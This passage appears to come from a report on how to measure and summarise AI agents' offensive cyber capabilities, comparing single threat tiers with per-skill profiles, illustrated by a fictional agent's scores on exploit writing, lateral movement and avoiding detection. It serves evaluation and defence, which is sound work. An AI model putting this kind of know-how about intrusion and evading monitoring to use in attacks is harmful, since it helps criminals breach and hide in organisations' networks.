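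Guru and colleagues also found that an attacker's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. That fits the idea that a person's tier is a poor guide to what they can do with an agent. But the score measures how worrying a case is, and Guru and colleagues caution that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Their explanation for GTG-1002 is also based mainly on one group. Across all the accounts, attackers who used only the chat interface had about the same risk scores as those who used agentic coding tools.

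Because the score combines the person, the model and the result, it could rise when Anthropic releases a better model, even if the attacker has learned nothing. Such a score is reasonable for a company deciding which accounts to investigate first, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know how dangerous the same people would be after losing access to Claude.

By September 2026, Anthropic was making the broader claim that AI has removed the skill advantage that used to separate state-sponsored hackers from lone criminals, according to CyberScoop's coverage of its latest threat report. If so, a defender would learn more from knowing which agent an attacker uses than from knowing the attacker's tier. But WDBO reports that Anthropic chose the cases in the report for being notable and novel, and said they weren't typical misuse. They are evidence of what some individuals have managed with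 AI, and most criminals with the same agent may achieve much less.

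## Capability profiles in place of one tier

A capability profile lets a tester report an agent's uneven skills without choosing between their mean and their minimum. But separate scores are only useful if readers know how people do on the same tasks, how reliable the scores are, and exactly which system produced them.

### What a profile has to contain

Every skill in the profile needs a name and some tasks that test it on its own. Jo and Wilson describe statistical models that distinguish tasks that require several skills from tasks that an agent can solve with any one of several skills. When a task requires more than one skill, a failure is hard to interpret. Suppose an agent has to find a password and then work out which machine accepts it. An agent that does the first step 80% of the time and the second 25% of the time completes 20% of these tasks, and so does an agent with the two rates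 reversed. A tester can tell the two agents apart by adding tasks in which the agent already has the password. When a task has several solutions, an agent can pass without the skill the tester had in mind.

Each skill also needs a human baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) proposes giving people the same tasks, instructions and tools as the AI system and reporting the share of people the system outperforms. The framework covers AI in general, so its human sample would represent all adults with at least a secondary education. That sample would be nearly useless for intrusion skills, because most adults can't write an exploit and an agent that managed one easy exploit would outperform almost everyone. Professional security testers would make a better comparison, though a small sample can't measure the very top of the range. An agent that beats all 40 testers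 in a sample might be slightly better than the best of them or far better.

The profile should also give a range for each score. Burnell and colleagues list three main sources of uncertainty: poor or repetitive tasks, tasks that measure something other than the named skill, and randomness in the system's answers. Repeating the test reduces only the uncertainty from randomness. A hundred runs of a badly worded task give a precise estimate of the wrong thing, so the true uncertainty is usually larger than the variation between runs.

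Costs should include failed attempts, as in Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, because an attacker has to pay for those too. The profile also has to include the model version, the harness and the test date. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the complete system, partly because developers often don't disclose how its parts work together. They accept the awkward consequence that a model seems to become more intelligent when somebody builds a better harness for it. This is hardly a problem for a defender, since an attacker will also use the complete system.

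### A sample report card

Suppose a laboratory tests a fictional agent called Heron 2 in its developer's standard harness in November 2026. Heron 2 gets one attempt at each of 40 tasks per skill, with an eight-hour limit and no human help. Forty professional testers each attempt a sample of the same tasks under the same conditions.

| Skill | Tasks completed | Testers outperformed | Likely range | Cost per success |
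|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown flaws | 24 of 40 | 90% | 75–97% | $900 |
| Writing exploits | 26 of 40 | 85% | 70–95% | $200 |
| Moving between machines | 14 of 40 | 30% | 15–50% | $60 |
| Recovering from a failed step | 12 of 40 | 20% | 10–35% | $40 |
| Avoiding detection | 6 of 40 | 10% | 3–25% | $150 |

On average, Heron outperforms 47% of the testers, so someone giving it a single grade might choose "tier III", near the middle of the Defense Science Board's scale. That label would be much less useful to a defender than the card.

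| Defender's question | Answer from "tier III" | Answer from the card |
|---|---|---|
| Will installing every fix keep it out? | Probably not | Probably not, because it finds unknown flaws |
| Is it worth dividing the network into zones? | Unclear | Yes, since most professionals are better at moving between machines |
| Will the alarms catch it? | Perhaps not, since tier III attackers hide well | Usually: the defenders noticed it in 34 of 40 tests |
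| What would 50 exploits cost an attacker? | No answer | About $10,000 |
| Will the result hold after an update? | No answer | Not necessarily, because it applies to one model and harness |

A defender can reasonably use the tier to answer the question about fixes. Using it to answer the question about alarms is worse than having no answer, because the Board's definition would wrongly lead the defender to expect a stealthy intruder.

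The card still can't predict whether Heron would break into a particular company. Multiplying the five success rates would give about 0.6%, but that assumes an intrusion needs each skill exactly once and that the outcomes are independent. Burnell and colleagues warn that tests of separate abilities don't replace end-to-end tests of a system in the setting where people will use it. So a company should also run Heron on a copy of its own network. If Heron gets stuck there, the card may help explain why.

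### Four ways to choose the axes

Researchers have designed profiles for different subjects and chosen their axes in different ways. At Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, Duggan, Thomas and colleagues (2007) profiled attackers in *Categorizing Threat*. In the Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) profile an AI model by the stages of an attack. Zhang profiles the people who might misuse a model, and Burnell and colleagues profile AI systems in general.

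| Design | Subject | Axes | How the designers chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duggan and colleagues | Attackers of any kind | Determination, stealth, time, technical staff, computer knowledge, physical knowledge, access | Professional judgement, from published literature and case studies |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | An AI model | Attack stages, for several types of attack | Records of real attacks and experts' estimates of cost |
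| Zhang | People using an AI model | Skill with AI, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money, time | Recurring themes in earlier work on attackers |
| Burnell and colleagues | Any AI system | Ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning | Psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science |

The Sandia design reduces an attacker's profile to a single level. Government analysts had classified information about attackers that they couldn't share with electricity companies, but they could share a level from 1 (most capable) to 8 (least capable). Each level stands for one fixed combination of the seven attributes. If no combination matches an attacker exactly, the analyst chooses the level with the most similar profile.

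That rule works badly for an amateur with an expert agent. Suppose one person has a few days, little determination, no stealth and no inside access, but uses Heron to find and exploit flaws. The rule puts this person at level 8, the lowest, even if Heron's skill counts as high computer knowledge, because the other six attributes still match that level. If the skill doesn't count, all seven match. Duggan and colleagues exclude expertise bought from outside, and they treat technology as a "multiplier" that can strengthen an attacker without changing the level. They also assume, reasonably for 2007, that a lone attacker can't have high knowledge, because one person can't run a research programme or share much information.

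The Sandia level also depends on who counts as one attacker. Duggan and colleagues gave the 2007 attacks on Estonian government, bank and newspaper websites a high level because they assumed a single organisation was responsible. They noted that if several groups had taken part, each would need its own analysis. An analyst would likewise have to decide whether to treat the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face as one attacker or several.

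Rodriguez and colleagues chose their axes by looking for stages that take attackers a lot of work. They reason that AI changes little by making an easy step easier, but could change a lot by replacing months of expert work. They compare their approach to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. Their basket contains seven common types of attack, including phishing and zero-day attacks. They chose these types based on how common and harmful each was and how much AI might help, using over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and databases of past incidents. They then used detailed records of real intrusions and a survey of experts to identify the stages that take a lot of work.

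This method ties each axis to something a defender can do, such as making a stage require more effort again. It fits an agent with uneven skills less well because it mostly measures the effort a stage takes human attackers. A person who types an expired password loses a few seconds and tries something else, but an agent might retry it all night. A tester who looked only for stages that take people a lot of effort could leave that weakness out of the profile.

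Zhang keeps the attributes separate. Each has five tiers except infrastructure, which has four, so the taxonomy's 29 tiers give 12,500 possible profiles. In one example, five criminals have rented servers, up to $1 million and a good command of AI tools, but they know little about their target and want to finish within a week. Zhang suggests testing whether a model would speed up their research into the target. A different test would be needed for attackers who already knew the target well. A defender could combine this profile with Heron's card, since the criminals' lack of knowledge may matter less when they have an agent to supply it.

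Some of Zhang's tier boundaries come from data, but the data don't always measure the same thing. For the time boundaries, Zhang combines how long terrorists spent planning attacks with how long intruders stayed in computer networks undetected. The typical intruder in 2025 went undetected for 14 days, but that figure excludes preparation before the break-in. Zhang acknowledges the mismatch and treats both sources as rough guides.

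The ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues propose could help a developer find out why an agent fails. Heron might retry a password because it forgot the earlier attempts, can't change its plan, or doesn't notice its own mistakes. Tests of memory, executive functions (which include planning) and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) might separate these explanations. But Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to establish how a weakness in each faculty affects practical work. The faculties are also of little direct use to a defender, because the defenses a defender can buy, such as better monitoring, don't target faculties like attention.

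### Dominance and the price of more axes

Two profiles can still be ranked if one dominates the other, meaning it is at least as high on every skill and higher on at least one. If a new version of Heron dominates the old one, it is the more capable attacker, and showing this doesn't require a rule for combining skill scores.

In Sandia's eight-level ranking, a higher-ranked attacker isn't always stronger in every respect. The higher-ranked level matches or exceeds the other on every attribute in 22 of the 28 possible pairs, but the remaining six involve a trade-off. For example, a level 2 attacker ranks above a level 4 attacker and has more time and staff, but knows less about computers. The level 4 attacker could be more dangerous in an attack that takes place entirely online.

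Adding axes makes dominance less likely. Suppose two agents have d unrelated skills, neither is more likely to lead on any of them, and there are no ties. Agent A leads on all of them with probability (1/2)^d, and so does agent B. The probability that one dominates the other is therefore

2 × (1/2)^d = 2^(1 − d).

If skills are unrelated, the chance that one of two agents is better at every skill is one half for two skills and about 3% for six. With ten agents and six such skills, a tester could expect to rank only one or two of the 45 pairs.

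Real skills are often correlated, which makes dominance more likely. The table gives the probabilities when scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of skills has the same correlation.

| Number of skills | Unrelated skills | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 69% |
| 6 | 3% | 29% | 55% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% | 46% |

The two tracks of AgentCyberRange had a correlation of 0.81, so a tester would expect one agent to dominate the other in about 12 of the 15 pairs. When each agent's scores are averaged over three attempts, this happens in all 15. But both tracks measure success at breaking in, so a third track for avoiding detection might rank the agents differently.

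If two agents can't be ranked, the tester has still learned that the better choice depends on the target. But adding axes has other drawbacks. Zhang cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, which is an argument against a card with thirty rows. Testing more skills with the same number of runs also makes the estimate for each skill less precise. If an agent completes 18 of 60 runs on one skill, its true success rate is probably between 19% and 43%. If the tester spreads the same 60 runs over six skills and the agent completes 3 of 10 on each, the range for each skill is 7% to 65%.

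### Noise, arbitrary axes, averaging and old results

Small samples can make an evenly skilled agent look jagged. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success at each of six skills, and a tester gives it ten runs per skill. By chance alone, its lowest score will average about 30% and its highest about 70%. With 40 runs per skill, the scores will still typically range from about 40% to 60%. A tester should therefore check whether the differences are larger than chance would produce before describing the agent as jagged. The tester can save runs by stopping early on skills where the result is already clear and concentrating on those where a decision is close. A single tier is still subject to this noise. If it were based on the minimum score, for instance, it would be set by whichever of the six results was most lowered by bad luck.

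The choice of axes is partly arbitrary, and different choices can lead to very different conclusions. Zhang gives the example of agencies that rate companies on their environmental and social records. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found that ratings from six major agencies had correlations of only 0.38 to 0.71, and that differences in which attributes the agencies measured accounted for 38% of the disagreement. Cyber profiles could diverge in the same way. But a single tier also depends on a choice of skills, and the reader usually can't see that choice. A sensible test for each axis is whether a different score would change what the reader does. Stealth meets this test for a company deciding whether to pay for night-time monitoring, but a separate row for each programming language probably doesn't.

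Many readers will average a profile, and even the designers of profiles tend to combine the scores. Sandia turned its seven attributes into one level, and Rodriguez and colleagues planned to give each model an overall "cost differential score". An average also depends on how the tester divides skills into rows. An agent with tier 5 exploit writing and tier 2 movement averages 3.5, but if the tester splits exploit writing into three rows, the average rises to 4.25. The tester can discourage averaging by replacing the total at the top of the card with a conclusion such as "likely to get in, unlikely to spread". Some readers will still calculate an average, but they can see the separate scores and try other weights.

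Profiles also go out of date quickly. In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges. Its success rate was 40% on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, but only 6.25% on exploiting vulnerabilities. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was far better at exploitation than at evading detection in Irregular's exercises. The tests were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The Gemini result was also uncertain, since 6.25% is what one success in 16 attempts would give, and the model could issue only 30 commands per challenge. Still, a defender relying on the older profile in 2026 would have worried about stealth and underestimated the risk of new exploits.

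A tier would have gone out of date just as fast. With a profile, the laboratory can at least retest each skill and publish which ones have changed. It can often reuse the human baseline, likely the slowest part to collect, because professional testers' abilities change more slowly than those of AI models. The baseline remains usable only while the tasks stay secret and the testers' tools stay roughly the same. Duggan and colleagues likewise recommended updating the Sandia matrix periodically, including adding columns when new kinds of capability appear.

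### Compromises between a tier and a profile

A tester can also publish a shorter summary that keeps part of the full profile's information. Suppose the laboratory converts Heron's scores into tiers from 1 to 6 and gets 5 for finding flaws and writing exploits, 2 for movement and recovery, and 1 for avoiding detection.

| Summary | Heron's result |
|---|---|
| Tier per stage | Getting in: 5. Spreading: 2. Staying hidden: 1 |
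| Tier range | Tier 1 to 5 |
| Tier with an exception | Tier 2, except tier 5 at getting in |
| Gate for each decision | Could it breach the outer defences? Yes. Could it reach the customer database? No |

A tier per stage keeps the most information. The Air Force similarly rates an adversary separately for each route into a system. But the existing tiers describe whole organisations, so the laboratory would need to define tier 5 at each stage by skill alone. A tier per stage also leaves out costs and uncertainty unless the laboratory adds them.

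A tier range is easy to misread. "Tier 1 to 5" could mean that Heron's skills differ widely, or that the tester doesn't know how good it is. Zhang, for instance, uses ranges to express uncertainty about an attacker or to describe a group of different attackers. Even a reader who knows that the range reflects uneven skills can't tell which ones are strong. An agent that moves through networks undetected but can't write exploits might have the same range as Heron.

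A tier with an exception is easy to remember and works well when only one skill stands out. Heron has two strong skills and three weak ones, so a tester could call it either tier 2 with exceptions or "tier 5, except at everything after getting in". The two descriptions contain nearly the same information, but a hurried reader will remember "tier 2" from one and "tier 5" from the other.

A gate tests what the reader wants to know. The tester must also state the conditions, such as the target, the time limit and the number of attempts. But the result rarely applies to another decision. For example, the answer to "Could it reach the customer database?" depends on where the company keeps the database. A gate can also make a small difference look large. If the pass mark is 50% and an agent succeeds in 12 of 20 runs, it passes, but its true success rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.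 A good gate therefore has three possible results: yes, no and not yet clear.

### Choosing an attacker for a trial

A tester who wants to imitate a real adversary needs a separate score for each skill the trial will test. Sandia's own red team used the generic matrix for a related purpose. Sandia Corporation's *Red Team Metrics* (2008) describes newer models that focus on threat levels instead of adversaries' names. Duggan and colleagues had argued that a name brings in assumptions from news coverage and personal opinion. Threat levels avoid those assumptions but still hide the trade-offs between attributes.

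The purpose of the trial determines whether the tester needs an agent that dominates the attacker or one that closely matches it. If an agent dominates a criminal group on every relevant skill and the defences stop the agent, they should probably stop the group too. If the agent gets through, the tester learns little about the group, which might have failed. A threat-representative trial therefore needs a close match, since an agent that is too strong is as unsuitable as one that is too weak.

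Heron is both. To imitate a competent criminal group that relies on published flaws, the tester could forbid Heron to use unknown ones and have a person take over after the first break-in. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that red teams can imitate AI-using attackers more realistically by combining an adversary's known techniques with evidence of where AI lowers that adversary's costs. In either case, a tier per stage is probably the best summary for planning the trial. The tester loses a simple way to compare trials, because two trials against "tier III" attackers may now involve quite different opponents. The tester should also keep the full card, because it has the information about costs and time limits needed for a trial that runs for several days.

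### Deciding on safeguards

A developer has to decide whether to restrict or release a model, so a set of gates is more useful than a description of the model's skills. Each gate should specify an attacker. Zhang found that the safety policies of twelve developers differ greatly on this point. The AI company Magic describes a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing time. Others refer to a "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attacker without defining the term, and several don't describe a cyber attacker.

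Whether a developer releases a model can depend on the budget it assumes an attacker has. Suppose a model produces a working exploit in 3% of its attempts. An attacker who can afford five independent attempts has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once, while one who can afford a hundred has a 95% chance. A developer that restricts models when this chance reaches 50% would release the model if it considered only the first attacker and restrict it if it considered the second.

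The developer should also test the model with hints, as in AgentCyberRange. Zhang recommends basing the hints on what the assumed attacker already knows, so that the model doesn't fail at a step where the attacker wouldn't need its help. For Heron, this would mean supplying a route through the network that has already been worked out, as an experienced criminal might.

Gates don't show how far below the threshold a model is. A model that rises from 5% to 45% gets a "no" each time, then suddenly a "yes" when it crosses the threshold. The developer should therefore keep recording the full profile, even if the gates alone decide the release. A profile can also show which safeguard is likely to matter. For Heron, restricting exploit writing would remove a strong skill, while restricting advice about stealth would remove little that it does well.

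### Setting defensive priorities

A company with a limited budget is probably best served by the full card, or at least by a tier for each stage, which it can compare with its own defences. It might be able to afford only one of three improvements, which are installing fixes faster, dividing its network into zones, and monitoring around the clock. Faster fixes would do little against the unknown flaws Heron exploits. Zones and monitoring both target Heron's weak skills, and the choice between them may depend on whether the company already has staff who can respond to an alarm at night.

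But the company also faces attackers besides Heron who depend on published flaws, and neglecting fixes would let them in. The company could reasonably collect cards for the agents and criminal groups it expects to meet and take the highest score for each skill. This combined profile exaggerates any single attacker's skills, but it allows for attackers who work together. If someone who is good at moving through networks rents Heron, the pair may come close to the combined profile.

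A small company without security staff may not be able to use five rows of percentages. For Heron, two sentences would be enough: "Expect it to get in even if you install every fix. It will probably set off an alarm and get stuck, so make sure somebody is watching and keep valuable data off the first server." This works like a tier with a noted exception, but it doesn't assign a tier. The summary leaves out the costs and ranges, so the company can't tell how confident to be or how soon the advice might change. The summary should at least include the date.

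A defender can't learn from any version of the profile which attacks to expect most often. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, and an agent's operator also chooses the targets. Heron might be able to find an unknown flaw for $900, but a criminal who can get into the same company with a stolen password has no reason to spend the money. To set priorities, the company needs records of recent intrusions as well as test scores.
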